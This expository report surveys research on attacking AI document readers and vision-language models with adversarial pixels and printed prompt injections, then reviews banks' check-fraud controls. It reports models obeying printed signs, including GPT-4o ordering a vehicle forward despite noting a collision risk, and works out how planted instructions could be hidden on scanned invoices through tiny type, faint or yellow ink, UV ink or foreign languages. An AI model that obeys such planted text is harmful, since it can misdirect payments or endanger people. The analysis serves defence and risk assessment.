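| | Printed and scanned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 (a larger neural network) | Digital | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Printed and scanned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.2% |

In digital form, a change of 16 fooled all three classifiers every time. After printing and scanning, it still always fooled the simplest one but never fooled the two neural networks. Much of the protection comes from laser printers, which have only black toner and imitate grey with patterns of dots. These patterns replace the attacker's carefully chosen shades.

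The protection varied between classifiers, however. A vision transformer called CaiT was also very vulnerable on paper at a change of 16, which the researchers consider invisible in print. A classifier's resistance to the digital attack did not predict its resistance to the printed one. The attackers also did not account for printing when they calculated the changes, so an attack optimised over simulated prints and scans might do better. Mahmood and colleagues point out that fooling even 5% of ovals could change the result of some close races.

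Text should be harder to attack than ballots. A ballot classifier only has to decide whether an oval is blank or marked, so any error gives the attacker the result they want. An invoice total can be misread in many ways, few of which would help a thief.

### Newer document readers

Models that read a page directly, without separate OCR, have the same weakness in digital tests. In *Counterfeit Answers* (2025), Pintore, Pintor and colleagues altered images of real invoices to make two small models, Pix2Struct and Donut, give a chosen answer to a question about the document. Faint changes across the whole page worked nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. Changes confined to a small square in one corner still worked nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct, but less than 20% on Donut.

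Controlling several answers at once was much harder, and the attack's success rate against Donut dropped almost to zero with just two. This is encouraging for invoice processing, where a system usually extracts several fields, although a thief may need to change only one. Pintore and colleagues also tested under conditions that favored the attacker, who had full access to the model and knew the exact question.

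A watermark can disrupt larger models as well. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, repeated the word "confidential" diagonally across digital pages and optimised the pixels inside the letters. The watermark made Qwen2.5-VL fail on 96.81% of the questions it had answered correctly on clean pages, and InternVL2.5 on 71.93%. An ordinary watermark in the same position caused failures on 4.01% and 8.90%, respectively. In more than 97% of their ratings, fifteen volunteers found the original text still fully readable.

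This attack ruins a model's answers but doesn't let the attacker choose what replaces them, so it is better suited to sabotage than to theft. It also requires access to the model's visual components. But Han and colleagues found that a watermark made for one model could strongly affect others from the same family or with the same type of image encoder. An attacker who knows that a commercial product is built on an open model may therefore be able to prepare the attack on a downloaded copy of that model.

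Some attacks assume access that a person posting a letter would not have. In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) did the most damage by combining changes to the pixels, the text and the boxes that OCR software draws around words. An outsider can influence those boxes only through the marks on the page.

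Attackers without access to a model's internals have had much less success. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to fool DeepSeek-OCR using only the text it returned, with up to 181 queries per page. None of nine test pages met their standard for success, which required the output to have almost nothing in common with the correct text, so the output may still have contained errors. More importantly, they never got the model to produce a text of their choice. On one demonstration page, the model fell into a loop and its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411, which a clerk would probably notice. The tests also used digital images, and the researchers warn that ordinary image compression can erase the small differences their method relies on.

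Document readers also make mistakes without any attacker, so a wrong number from one is weak evidence of an attack. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 18 systems on images with simulated damage such as blur, warping and shifted colours. On a set made up mostly of documents, receipts and photographed text, the average system kept 82.6% of its normal accuracy under the type of damage that affected it most. For charts, tables and geometry diagrams, the figure was 67.6%.

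### Why an attacker may not need a misreading

Planting an instruction for an AI agent is easier than making a machine misread text, because the instruction works when the agent reads it correctly. Printing or scanning can remove the tiny changes that cause a misreading, but a planted instruction survives as long as its letters stay legible, which printers, scanners and OCR software are designed to ensure.

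Planting an instruction also takes less technical knowledge than making tiny changes that cause a misreading. The successful attacks on text needed access to the model's internals, a closely related model or thousands of confidence scores. Anyone who can write a plausible office note can attempt to plant an instruction, and rewording it takes no calculation.

An attacker can also gain more from a planted instruction than from a misreading. Song and Shmatikov could only swap words that looked alike, and Balkanski and colleagues had to accept an amount that both check-reading models could be pushed towards. Even a misreading that works perfectly only puts a false value in a field. A misread name or date would not have made the agent in TrendAI's passport demonstration look up other customers' records.

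The check reader's cross-check would not help against an instruction planted on a check either. It compares the amount in figures with the amount in words, and these still agree if someone adds a sentence addressed to an AI system elsewhere on the check.

People can read the sentence too, so much depends on whether legible printed commands work in practice and how well an attacker can hide them. Adversarial changes might eventually help hide them. Pintore and colleagues suggest that their method could make a document reader output a command that isn't visible on the page, which a second model would then follow, but they did not test this. The answers they forced were short phrases such as "No Answer", and a hidden command on paper would still have to work after printing and scanning.

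## Do printed instructions work on AI systems that see, and can they be hidden from people?

Instructions printed on paper can work on AI systems that see. Researchers have used them to send a robot car towards an obstacle and to get false answers about photographs from smart glasses. Hiding the text from people is harder, because most ways of making print harder for a clerk to see also make it harder for a machine to read.

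### Signs in front of a camera

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues tested printed signs on ten vision-language models. They assumed that the attacker can put up a sign but can't query the target system or learn what its user will ask. To make up for these limits, they addressed the sign to the system by name. In a small trial, they told four models that their name was Nova. All four obeyed an instruction addressed to Nova and ignored one addressed to Bob. AI office products also have public names, so someone planting an instruction on an invoice could try addressing it to the product by name.

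The main tests ran in two simulators, one of city streets and one of indoor rooms. The models, all from 2024, answered questions, planned tasks and gave directions. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases, but at most 35% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The physical test used a small ground vehicle that sent camera pictures to a model and received driving commands back. The researchers tested six models on navigation only, and the attack's success rate ranged from 80% to 98%.

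These rates may overstate how often the attacks worked. Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the target word appeared anywhere in the response, so a model that quoted the sign to warn the user would count as fooled.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the vehicle's model with and without a printed sign. They parked a second robot vehicle in front of the first, so that the right command was to stop, and the sign said to go ahead. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4% of cases without the sign, 88% with the sign on the parked vehicle, and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% without the sign to 54% with it on the parked vehicle and 42% with it beside the vehicle. In one response, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could collide with something but still told it to proceed, because the sign suggested that this was safe.

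*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest test and found the lowest success rates. The researchers printed texts of up to 15 words, put them up indoors, and took more than 200 photographs through Meta smart glasses. They gave twelve models the photographs and six kinds of task, such as pointing the wearer to the exit or judging whether the way ahead was safe. When the task was to find the exit, an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign. The table shows the success rate at four distances for five of the models.

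| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 46.8% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 4.8% | 0% | 2.4% |

Dim light and a 45-degree view made less difference than distance. A larger size did not protect a model. The largest Qwen model was the most vulnerable of the twelve, while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters followed the sign in less than 10% of cases at every distance.

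Li and colleagues give a maximum real-world success rate of 60% in their abstract, but their results by task include several rates of 100%. Each 100% figure describes one model on one task, in bright photographs taken within two metres. Qwen3-VL-235B reached 100% on three tasks, including the exit and the safety judgement, but only 8% when the sign's instruction was to describe an event negatively. Most of these rates are multiples of 1/26, so 100% probably means 26 photographs out of 26. The researchers don't say which result the 60% comes from. It may be an average over tasks, because Qwen3-VL-235B's mean rate at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres works out at 59.5%. For an attacker with one specific goal, the rate for that task is more useful than the average.

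*SceneTAP*, an earlier study by Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), is often cited as evidence that printed text can fool these models while blending into its surroundings, but its support for this is limited. The researchers printed and photographed only four examples and give no success rate for physical tests. The text was usually a false answer of one to three words, such as the name of the wrong food on the wall above a freezer, so it was closer to a false label than to a command. ChatGPT rated how natural the text looked, with average scores from 4.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

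### What carries over to a scanned page

A scanner removes most of the conditions that made the signs fail. In Ling and colleagues' physical tests, the sign worked in 67% to 99% of cases when seen from straight ahead, depending on the model, but in only 3% to 31% at 60 degrees, although they describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle. Moving the camera from one metre to five, or driving over rough ground, also cut the rates sharply. On an office's flatbed scanner, the page lies flat at a fixed distance under even light and fills the picture, without the sender having to arrange any of this.

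A system that reads invoices has much less reason to follow instructions on the page than a system that drives, which has to obey some signs. Burbano and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car must be able to follow a person directing traffic with a sign. The researchers who used printed signs measured answers, directions and driving commands, but none tested whether a printed sheet could make an agent change a supplier's bank details or release a payment.

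The closest test to that used digital documents. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) added a line of text to the top of 100 document images, each paired with an ordinary question about its contents. The model also had a tool, with instructions to use it only if the user's request required it. An attack succeeded only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right details, such as those for paying a bill from a bank account. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made the call in 47% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%.

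Those rates required up to 1,600 tries per document, with software revising the text after each round. When the researchers reused wordings that had worked before, without revising them, they succeeded in only 6% of cases against Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but in 75% against Gemini. They also tested tuned texts in conditions closer to a postal attack. When they moved a text to a different document with a different question, it worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Texts tuned on Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker who tunes a text at home and then posts one sheet should therefore expect a success rate well above zero, though much lower than the headline rates.

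A model's resistance to stock wordings is a poor guide to its resistance to tuned ones. When Zhang and colleagues presented their stock attacks as images in a document-reading test, none of the five Anthropic and OpenAI models called the attacker's tool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called it in 55.4% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 64.3%. In a second test, with agents that worked through tasks in several steps, the highest rate among the same five models was 7.7%, for GPT-5.4 mini. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stayed at zero in both tests, yet Chen and colleagues used tuned wordings to get these two models to make an exact call in nearly half of cases.

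Wording also mattered more than appearance in the tests on simulated drones and cars. Burbano and colleagues compared badly worded signs in an optimised design with well-worded signs in a plain one. In the drone-landing task, GPT-4o followed the badly worded signs in 6% of cases and the well-worded plain ones in 26%. When signs had both good wording and an optimised design, it followed them in 73%. In a task where a drone had to identify a police car, well-worded plain signs worked in 87% of cases. This helps attackers who use paper documents, where plain black type is normal and a colourful panel would stand out.

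An attacker who sends an invoice can also guess that the office's prompt asks for the supplier, the date and the amount, though not its exact words. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed a command 18 to 30 percentage points more often when the command repeated the user's question. The attacker can easily add a second sheet to the envelope, too. When commands had a page to themselves, the same model obeyed about half of those to add a marker and about three-quarters of those to reformat its answer, compared with 5% and 11% when they were inside the document. The wording differed as well, so the extra page may not explain the whole increase.

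### How small can the print be?

The size of printed type in a scan depends on the type size and the scanner's resolution. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so type of $p$ points, scanned at $r$ dots per inch, has a height in pixels of

$$h = \frac{p}{72} \times r$$

Three-point type is 3/72 × 200, or about 8 pixels, high at 200 dots per inch and 12.5 pixels high at 300 dots per inch. These heights are for the whole line of type, and a capital letter takes up roughly 70% of that.

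| Type size | Height on paper | Pixels at 200 dpi | Pixels at 300 dpi | Pixels at 600 dpi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.35 mm | 2.8 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 points | 1.1 mm | 8.3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 6 points | 2.1 mm | 16.7 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 points | 3.5 mm | 27.8 | 41.7 | 83.3 |

Vision-language models stop reading text reliably when the type shrinks to about 8 pixels. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, put 1,000 harmful requests into images at twelve type sizes and measured how often four models complied. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with about 1% of requests or fewer. Sonnet's rate rose to 10.5% at 8 pixels and 21.6% at 10, then levelled off, and the other models followed a similar curve. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions in the image, so the test measures how large type must be for a model to read and act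 on it, not how often a model would obey it against a user's wishes.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack at different type sizes, and the results differed greatly between models. With type 8 pixels high, it worked in 7% of cases on Opus 4.7, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 12 pixels, the rates were 12%, 34% and 71%. If the same held for paper, three-point type scanned at 200 dots per inch, or about 8 pixels high, would rarely work on the first two models and usually work on Gemini. Scanning at 300 dots per inch would raise the height to about 12 pixels and make GPT-5.5 several times more vulnerable.

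Real scans are probably less favourable to the attacker, because toner spreads a little and scanning softens edges. The software may also shrink the image before the model receives it. A letter-size page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 2,550 pixels wide. If the software reduces the width to 1,024 pixels, three-point type shrinks from 12.5 pixels to 5, which is below the smallest size Balakrishnan and colleagues tested. When Chen and colleagues halved the resolution of their attack images and enlarged them again, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 25% on Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 57% on Gemini.

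Liu and colleagues saw the same effect on whole pages. Qwen followed one kind of command more often, by over 25 percentage points, when the page image was widened from 704 to 1,280 pixels, and also when the type was enlarged from 20 to 32. On letter-size paper, those widths correspond to about 83 and 150 dots per inch, so an ordinary office scan has more detail than any page in that test. Qwen also answered legitimate questions less well on the lowest-resolution pages. An office that lowers its scan resolution to make tiny print unreadable may make account numbers unreadable too.

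People read small and awkward text fairly well, and signs stopped working on most of the older models tested while people could still read them. Ling and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate how legible the signs in their simulations were. When the object carrying the text shrank from 13% of the picture to 5%, the volunteers still rated it 4 out of 5, but the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the street simulator fell from 72% to zero. Turning the text by 45 degrees didn't lower the volunteers' rating, but it cut the success rate on every model.

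High-resolution scanning could reverse that order. One-point type is about a third of a millimetre high, too small for most people to read without a magnifier, and it would look like a thin ruled line. Scanned at 600 dots per inch, it would be 8 pixels high, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed instructions of that size most of the time in digital tests. None of these studies tried this with printed text, and an office printer might not form such small letters clearly enough. Offices also seldom scan everyday post at that resolution.

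Some attackers on the web already use type this small. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,358 instructions hidden in web pages with type of one pixel or less, and 2,397 hidden with colours close to the background. These tricks work when software reads the page's code, where a letter is the same at any size, but a camera would record a one-pixel letter as a dot.

### Faint ink and black-and-white scans

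Some vision-language models read faint text better than others. Chen and colleagues placed their text on a band and reduced the contrast by changing the band's shade in steps from black to almost the colour of the page. Opus 4.7 stopped obeying the text about two-thirds of the way through, when GPT-5.5 still obeyed in 13% of cases. Neither obeyed by the last step. Gemini's rate barely changed, and it still obeyed in 77% of cases at the last step.

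Faint text is easier to hide in a photograph than on an invoice, because a photograph has shadows and textures that help to disguise the letters, while the blank parts of an invoice are plain white. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers blended instructions into even-coloured areas of photographs, using letters only slightly lighter or darker than their surroundings. The best version succeeded in 64% of attempts.

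A scan may be binarized, or converted to pure black and white, before a model receives it. Depending on the cutoff between black and white, faint grey letters either become as black as the rest of the text or vanish. Some programs set the cutoff separately for each part of the page by comparing a pixel with its neighbours, and these can turn even a very pale line on clean paper black. A colour or greyscale scan keeps the letters faint, and whether the instructions work then depends on the model.

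The sender can't see any of these settings, so they can't predict whether faint ink will work. Opus 4.7 ignored low-contrast text in Chen and colleagues' test, but binarization could turn such text black before the model receives the page. The text would then be clear to anyone who opened the scan, even if the clerk who opened the envelope had seen only a faint smudge.

Pale colours are more likely to disappear. Suppose that yellow ink scans with values of 255 for red, 255 for green and 150 for blue, and white paper with 255 for all three. A common formula for converting colour to grey is

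$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

which gives about 243 for the ink and 255 for the paper. A difference of 105 levels in the blue part of the image has shrunk to 12, and a cutoff of 200 turns both ink and paper white. A colour scan keeps the full difference. Yellow on white is also hard for people to see, so this hiding place might suit an office that scans in colour and sends the image straight to a vision-language model. It would fail in an office that binarizes with a fixed cutoff. This is arithmetic, and none of these studies tested yellow print on a scanner.

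Combining small type with faint ink is difficult on an ordinary black-and-white laser printer. As the ballot experiment showed, such a printer imitates grey with a pattern of black dots. The dots are typically about a quarter of a millimetre apart (100 rows to the inch), but the strokes of three-point letters are only about a tenth of a millimetre wide, so the pattern would break them into specks. Solid black or solid yellow text avoids this problem, but then either its size or its colour alone has to hide it.

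### Ink that needs ultraviolet light

Fluorescent ink can be invisible in normal light and glow under an ultraviolet lamp. Li and colleagues printed some of their signs with it but did not report a separate success rate for those signs. An attacker with a lamp near someone wearing smart glasses could choose when the text appears, though people can also see the text while it glows.

Someone who sends a document cannot control the light it is scanned under. An ordinary office scanner uses white light that contains little ultraviolet, so the ink should leave little or no trace in the image. Many passport readers take a second picture under ultraviolet light to check security marks, but the instruction would reach a language model only if the software passed that picture to the model or to OCR. These are inferences from how the inks and machines work, because Li and colleagues used glasses, not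 a scanner. A forensic examiner would probably find the text, because examiners routinely look at documents under special light.

### Text that people can see but don't read

An instruction in plain black type can still be hidden from a clerk who doesn't read the language it is written in. Ling and colleagues tested instructions in English, Chinese, French and Spanish on six models. GPT-4o followed them in 95% of cases in English and 87% or 88% in the other languages. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% in English to between 19% and 24% in the others, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 85% to between 23% and 33%. Burbano and colleagues also made simulated cars turn by using signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English, though they report these as single examples.

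Newer models handle more languages well, so the gap has probably narrowed since 2024. On an invoice from a foreign supplier, a line in the supplier's language wouldn't look odd. The main technical obstacle is OCR software set up only for English. It would probably turn Chinese into nonsense, but it would get most Spanish words right apart from the accents.

Ordinary small print may hide instructions even better, because a clerk can read it but has little reason to when the total and the account number are elsewhere on the page. Six-point type, about the size of the terms and conditions on many invoices, is nearly 17 pixels at 200 dots per inch. In Chen and colleagues' test, instructions in 16-pixel type succeeded 24% of the time on Opus 4.7, 43% on GPT-5.5 and 82% on Gemini.

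Chen and colleagues got their best results with the text at the top of the page, where a person is most likely to notice it, so effective instructions are somewhat harder to hide. When they moved the text to the middle, success fell to 18% on Opus 4.7, zero on GPT-5.5 and 63% on Gemini. They didn't report results for the foot of the page, where small print usually goes. In an office that runs OCR first, size and position on the page should matter less.

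None of these researchers measured whether someone processing a pile of invoices would notice the text. Ling and colleagues' volunteers rated how clearly they could read a sign, not whether they would have stopped to read it. People in a real mailroom might notice the text more or less often than an attacker expects, particularly if an agent handles most of the post and a person opens only the exceptions.

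Tiny type, faint or yellow ink and fluorescent ink work only if the scanner's settings preserve them. An office can block much of this text by scanning at moderate resolution in black and white with a fixed cutoff, although a high cutoff would darken some faint text instead of erasing it. Text on the back of a sheet reaches the software only if the machine scans both sides, and stays unnoticed only if nobody turns the page over. Instructions in a foreign language or ordinary small print depend almost entirely on people not reading them. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's equipment has good reason to prefer these two methods, since a scanner that failed to capture six-point black type would also miss the payment terms.

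## What did banks learn from check fraud?

Banks learned to compare each check with a separate record of what the account holder had written, because examining the check alone was no longer enough. In the United States this became urgent after 2004, when a new law let banks send each other images of checks and destroy the originals. A bank with only the image of a check is in much the same position as an office whose AI agent reads scanned invoices, except that thieves have been testing the banks' controls for more than twenty years.

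### The frauds and the paper

An alteration is an unauthorised change to a genuine check, usually to the amount or the payee. *Check Fraud*, a guide by a group of US agencies that included the FBI (Check Fraud Working Group, 1999), gives an example. A customer pays a door-to-door salesman $69.99 by check and writes the amount at the far right of the spaces for figures and words. The salesman adds a 9 in front of the figures and "Nine Hundred" in front of the words, and cashes the check for $969.99.

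That thief didn't have to erase anything, but in check washing, a thief removes some of the ink with chemicals and writes in new details. In another of the guide's examples, criminals stole checks payable to "Johnson Co.", replaced "Co." with "Cooper" and cashed the checks with false identification.

A counterfeit check is a fake printed with stolen or invented account details. According to the Federal Reserve's *Types of Fraudulent Checks*, a forged check is usually a genuine blank check signed without the account holder's authority. In a forged endorsement, the thief leaves the front of the check unchanged and signs the back as the payee.

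Bank staff used to catch many fake checks by handling them. The Check Fraud Working Group told tellers to look for paper that felt slippery, colours that smeared under a moist finger, and personal checks without a perforated edge. Tellers could also examine the MICR line, the row of magnetic ink characters that gives the bank, account and check number. Genuine magnetic ink is dull and flat, so shiny or raised characters suggested a fake.

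Check printers added features that were hard to copy or that exposed tampering. The OCC (1996), the US regulator of national banks, listed watermarks, microprinting, reflective holographic stripes, security inks, and chemicals that make the word "void" appear when someone tries to alter a check. The *Security Glossary* of the US Government Printing Office describes a background ink that rubs off when someone tries to erase the writing on top of it.

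Most of these features make a check harder to copy or erase. They do much less against writing added in a blank space, which is how $69.99 became $969.99. A planted instruction is also an addition, so someone holding a genuine check could write one on the memo line without disturbing the watermark or setting off the chemicals.

### When banks stopped moving paper

Before 2004, the bank that accepted a check for deposit generally had to get the original to the bank that would pay it, often by air, unless that bank had agreed to accept an electronic version. The Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, known as Check 21, changed this when it took effect on October 28, 2004. The Chicago Fed's *Implementing the Check 21 Act* (2005) explains that a bank may now take the original out of circulation, a step called truncation, and send a substitute check instead. The substitute is a printout with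 images of both sides of the original, a working MICR line and a statement that it is a legal copy.

Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions governing substitute checks*, a printout of a check is the legal equivalent of the original for all purposes if it accurately shows all the information on the front and back. The paying bank can't insist on receiving the original check, and the other bank can destroy it.

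At first, banks used substitute checks mainly for large amounts, where getting the money sooner was worth the cost. After nine months, substitute checks made up about 1% of the checks that the Federal Reserve Banks processed but about 10% of the value. The printouts were meant as a temporary step toward a fully electronic system, which arrived within a little over a decade. By early 2017, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2018), the Reserve Banks were receiving more than 99.99% of checks electronically.

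Banks in an informal Chicago Fed survey rated fraud the highest of five risks from replacing paper checks with images, because an image might not show that a check was forged or altered. But electronic checks also clear faster and pass through fewer hands, so a thief has less time to withdraw the money before the paying bank objects. Hurst, in *Security Problems With Check 21*, estimated that the time between a deposit in San Francisco and presentment in Philadelphia could shrink from three or four days to one.

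### Which features survive a scan

An image-survivable feature is a security mark that a bank can still verify in a scanned image. The mark must remain legible in a small, purely black-and-white image, because that is what banks almost everywhere exchange. The better greyscale image usually stays with the bank that made it or is thrown away, according to *Image Survivable Features, and Their Importance in Document Security*, published by the check-scanner maker Digital Check.

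The table combines the lists from Hurst and Digital Check.

| Feature | What is left in the image |
|---|---|
| Chemical and heat-sensitive reactions | Nothing to test, because the test needs the original paper |
| Security threads and fluorescent fibres | Nothing to test, for the same reason |
| Watermarks, embossing, foil and holograms | Little of use |
| Microprinting and gradual colour blends | Usually lost, because they need a finer scan |
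| Fine line patterns that make alterations visible | Often lost at low resolution |
| Background that shows "VOID" when copied | Can appear on the image of a genuine check |
| Ultraviolet ink | Readable only if the scanner has an ultraviolet light |
| Check number with a built-in arithmetic test | Survives |
| Coded number or bar code | Survives, though shrinking and repeated imaging can damage a bar code |
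| Signature and typeface | Can still be compared with known examples |
| Data hidden in the printed design | Survives if the image is good |

The security features that survive when a check is scanned are mostly information that software can read and test, while those lost are mostly physical properties of the sheet. Many UK checks, for example, carry a code that contains the account number, the bank's code and the check number in scrambled form. A computer unscrambles the code and compares the result with the MICR line. A newer version also puts the payee, amount and date into a bar code, but only on checks printed by computer, because those details must be available when the bar code is printed. Equiniti, a company that issues checks in the UK, treats any mismatch between the code and the rest of the check as suspected fraud.

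### Do survivable features stop fraud?

Hurst quotes the printing company Standard Register, which reviewed these features and concluded that "there are no known image-survivable security features that are fully effective."

The Financial Services Technology Consortium, a group of banks, vendors and government agencies, was much more hopeful. American Banker's *FSTC* reports that the group narrowed 60 features from 50 vendors down to 13, then tested 28 combinations of equipment, image type and resolution. On full-size images, five of the features survived more than 90% of the time, while two others failed at low resolutions. Frank Jaffe, who led the project, said that "by and large they work quite well". The group didn't name the successful features, for fear of helping criminals, but Jaffe said they were bar codes, proprietary machine-readable symbols, and elements of the check's design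 such as typefaces and borders.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Hardly any security measure is "fully effective", and a mark that survives scanning 90% of the time can still be a poor basis for rejecting checks. The Federal Reserve Board reports that in March 2018, banks returned 0.015% of the checks collected through the Reserve Banks (150 per million) because of a claimed alteration or forgery. If a mark were unreadable on 10% of genuine checks, a bank that stopped every check without a readable mark would stop about 100,000 good checks per million to catch at most 150 bad ones. Even at 99% survival, it would stop about 10,000 good ones. A code that is readable but gives the wrong amount is much stronger evidence of fraud than one that is missing or smudged.

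The other difficulty is getting banks to look for the same marks. Jaffe compared the variety of features to the Tower of Babel, and one feature worked only with a specialised camera. Digital Check warns that a bank can print whatever it likes on its own checks, but has no guarantee that the bank scanning them will look for it.

The UK's coded numbers largely solve this problem, and there is some evidence that they work. Financial IT's *Financial Industry Warned of Continuing Fraud* reports that speakers from DXC, which handles check clearing for NatWest, claimed survivable features had cut fraud by 80%. The article gives no period or method for that figure, so it is weak evidence.

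National statistics are more informative. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), losses from check fraud in 2025 were the lowest ever reported. Losses fell by 53% in a year for counterfeits and by 67% for altered checks, but rose by 21% for stolen checks with forged signatures. This is the pattern we would expect if the codes worked, because a stolen blank check already has a valid code. But there were only 795 cases in all, and UK Finance does not attribute the fall to the codes.

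American banks report a different trend. In a survey of more than 400 risk professionals for Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), 63% of institutions had seen attempted check fraud in the previous year. Counterfeits had increased for 32% of respondents and check washing for 21%. The Federal Reserve's *Help Your Business Customers Prevent Check Fraud* still recommends checks with microprinting and watermarks. These features can help a teller who holds the original, but they do little for a bank that receives only a black-and-white image.

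### Checking against a list

Positive pay matches checks against the issuer's own list. Because it doesn't depend on the paper, the Chicago Fed expected it to work just as well with substitute checks as with originals.

Suppose a company writes check 2041 to Johnson Co. for $69.99. That day, it sends its bank a file with the check's number, amount and payee. A thief steals the check, raises the amount to $969.99 in both figures and words, and deposits it at another bank.

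1. The thief's bank sends an image of the check to the company's bank and requests $969.99.
2. The company's bank looks up check 2041 in the file and finds $69.99.
3. Because of the $900 difference, the bank treats the check as an exception and notifies the company.
4. An employee looks at the image and tells the bank to return the check.

The last step, the customer's decision, has a deadline. At one US bank it is 3:30 pm Eastern time, according to First Citizens' *Reverse Positive Pay*.

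Comparing a check with the customer's list of issued checks can catch an altered amount even if the thief's handwriting is perfect. The cross-check between figures and words, which made commercial check readers harder to fool, would miss this fraud because the two agree. Comparing against the list would also work if the written amount were unaltered but a few changed pixels had made the software read $969.99. It works whether the thief deceived a teller, an OCR program or a language model, as long as the bank compares the list with the amount it is actually about to pay.

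A bank that matches only the number and the amount can miss a changed payee name. If the thief had washed out "Co." and typed "Cooper", the check would still be number 2041 for $69.99, and the bank would pay it. Payee matching compares the name as well, but it is harder to automate because the software has to read the name from the image. The patent *System and method for detecting cheque fraud* describes a system that tries four recognition engines and sends the check to a person if none finds a match with the original details.

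The next table shows what each kind of matching would do, assuming the software reads the check correctly. The results follow from the matching rules, not from an experiment.

| What someone has done | Number and amount | Number, amount and payee |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the amount | Stopped | Stopped |
| Changed the payee | Paid | Stopped |
| Signed a stolen blank check | Stopped, because the number isn't on the list | Stopped |
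| Made a counterfeit with an invented number | Stopped | Stopped |
| Copied an issued check exactly and deposited the copy first | Paid | Paid |
| Forged the payee's endorsement | Paid | Paid |
| Added a sentence addressed to an AI system | Paid | Paid |

In the last case the bank is right to pay, because the company does owe that amount to that payee.

Positive pay also requires some work from the customer. First Citizens offers a "reverse" version for companies that write few checks. The bank sends the company a list of the checks that have come in, and the company compares them with its own records. The company doesn't have to send a daily file, but it relies on an employee to do the comparison carefully and on time.

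India built the comparison into its national clearing system instead of leaving it to each bank. The Reserve Bank of India's *Positive Pay System for Cheque Truncation System* (2020) required banks to offer the service from January 2021 for checks of 50,000 rupees or more. The account holder sends details such as the date, payee and amount by text message, app or cash machine. The clearing system compares them with the check and alerts both banks to any difference. The service is optional for customers, though banks may require it for checks of 500,000 rupees or more. The clearing system's dispute process accepts only checks that comply with the rules, which gives customers a reason to use the service.

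### Paying the same check twice

Banks have to combine a list of issued checks with a record of those already paid. Otherwise, a thief could deposit the same image at several banks, or photograph a check with a banking app and then deposit the paper somewhere else. A check can also be paid twice by accident if a bank processes both the original and its image. The Federal Reserve's *Check Image Analysis* describes software that searches for duplicate images across branches, cash machines and other ways of making deposits.

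US law makes banks liable for duplicates that get through. A bank that passes on a substitute check and receives payment guarantees that nobody will have to pay the same check again. This applies even if the bank knew nothing of the fraud. BankersOnline reproduces an official example in which a depositor sends one check electronically to banks A and B. Each makes a substitute check and collects the money from bank C, which can then claim its loss from either of them.

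The Clearing House (2022) sets out a later rule for checks deposited by phone. The bank that accepted the photograph must compensate another bank that later accepts the original and loses money because the check has already been paid. The second bank can't claim if the back of the check said something like "for mobile deposit only", because it should have noticed those words. Miller Nash's *Reg CC Goes Paperless* explains that many in the industry expected the rule to discourage banks from offering phone deposits, while others thought the bank taking the photograph was in the best position to prevent duplicates.

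Offices can look for duplicate invoices in the same way. That would stop an agent from paying one invoice twice, but it wouldn't help with an instruction on an invoice that arrives only once.

### Who bears the loss

The rules on check fraud generally put the loss on the bank that had the best chance of preventing it. Since the English case *Price v. Neal* in 1762, the paying bank has borne the loss when someone forges the account holder's signature, on the assumption that it can best recognise its own customer's signature. When someone alters a check, the bank that accepted the deposit typically bears the loss, because it could have inspected the check.

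Without the original, it can be impossible to tell whether an image with the wrong payee shows a genuine check that someone washed or a counterfeit printed from scratch. In 2006, two US appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about which to assume. Since January 1, 2019, a Federal Reserve Board rule has had courts presume an alteration in disputes between banks over electronic and substitute checks. A bank can overcome the presumption by showing that forgery is more likely or that nobody changed the check. Keeping the paper can also be worth money, because the presumption ends if someone produces the original for all the banks to examine.

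Check 21 also protects banks that receive an image. The bank that created the substitute check, and every bank that passed it on for payment, must cover any loss caused by the recipient getting a substitute instead of the original. If nobody has broken a guarantee, compensation is limited to the amount of the check plus interest and expenses. The recipient gets less if it was careless.

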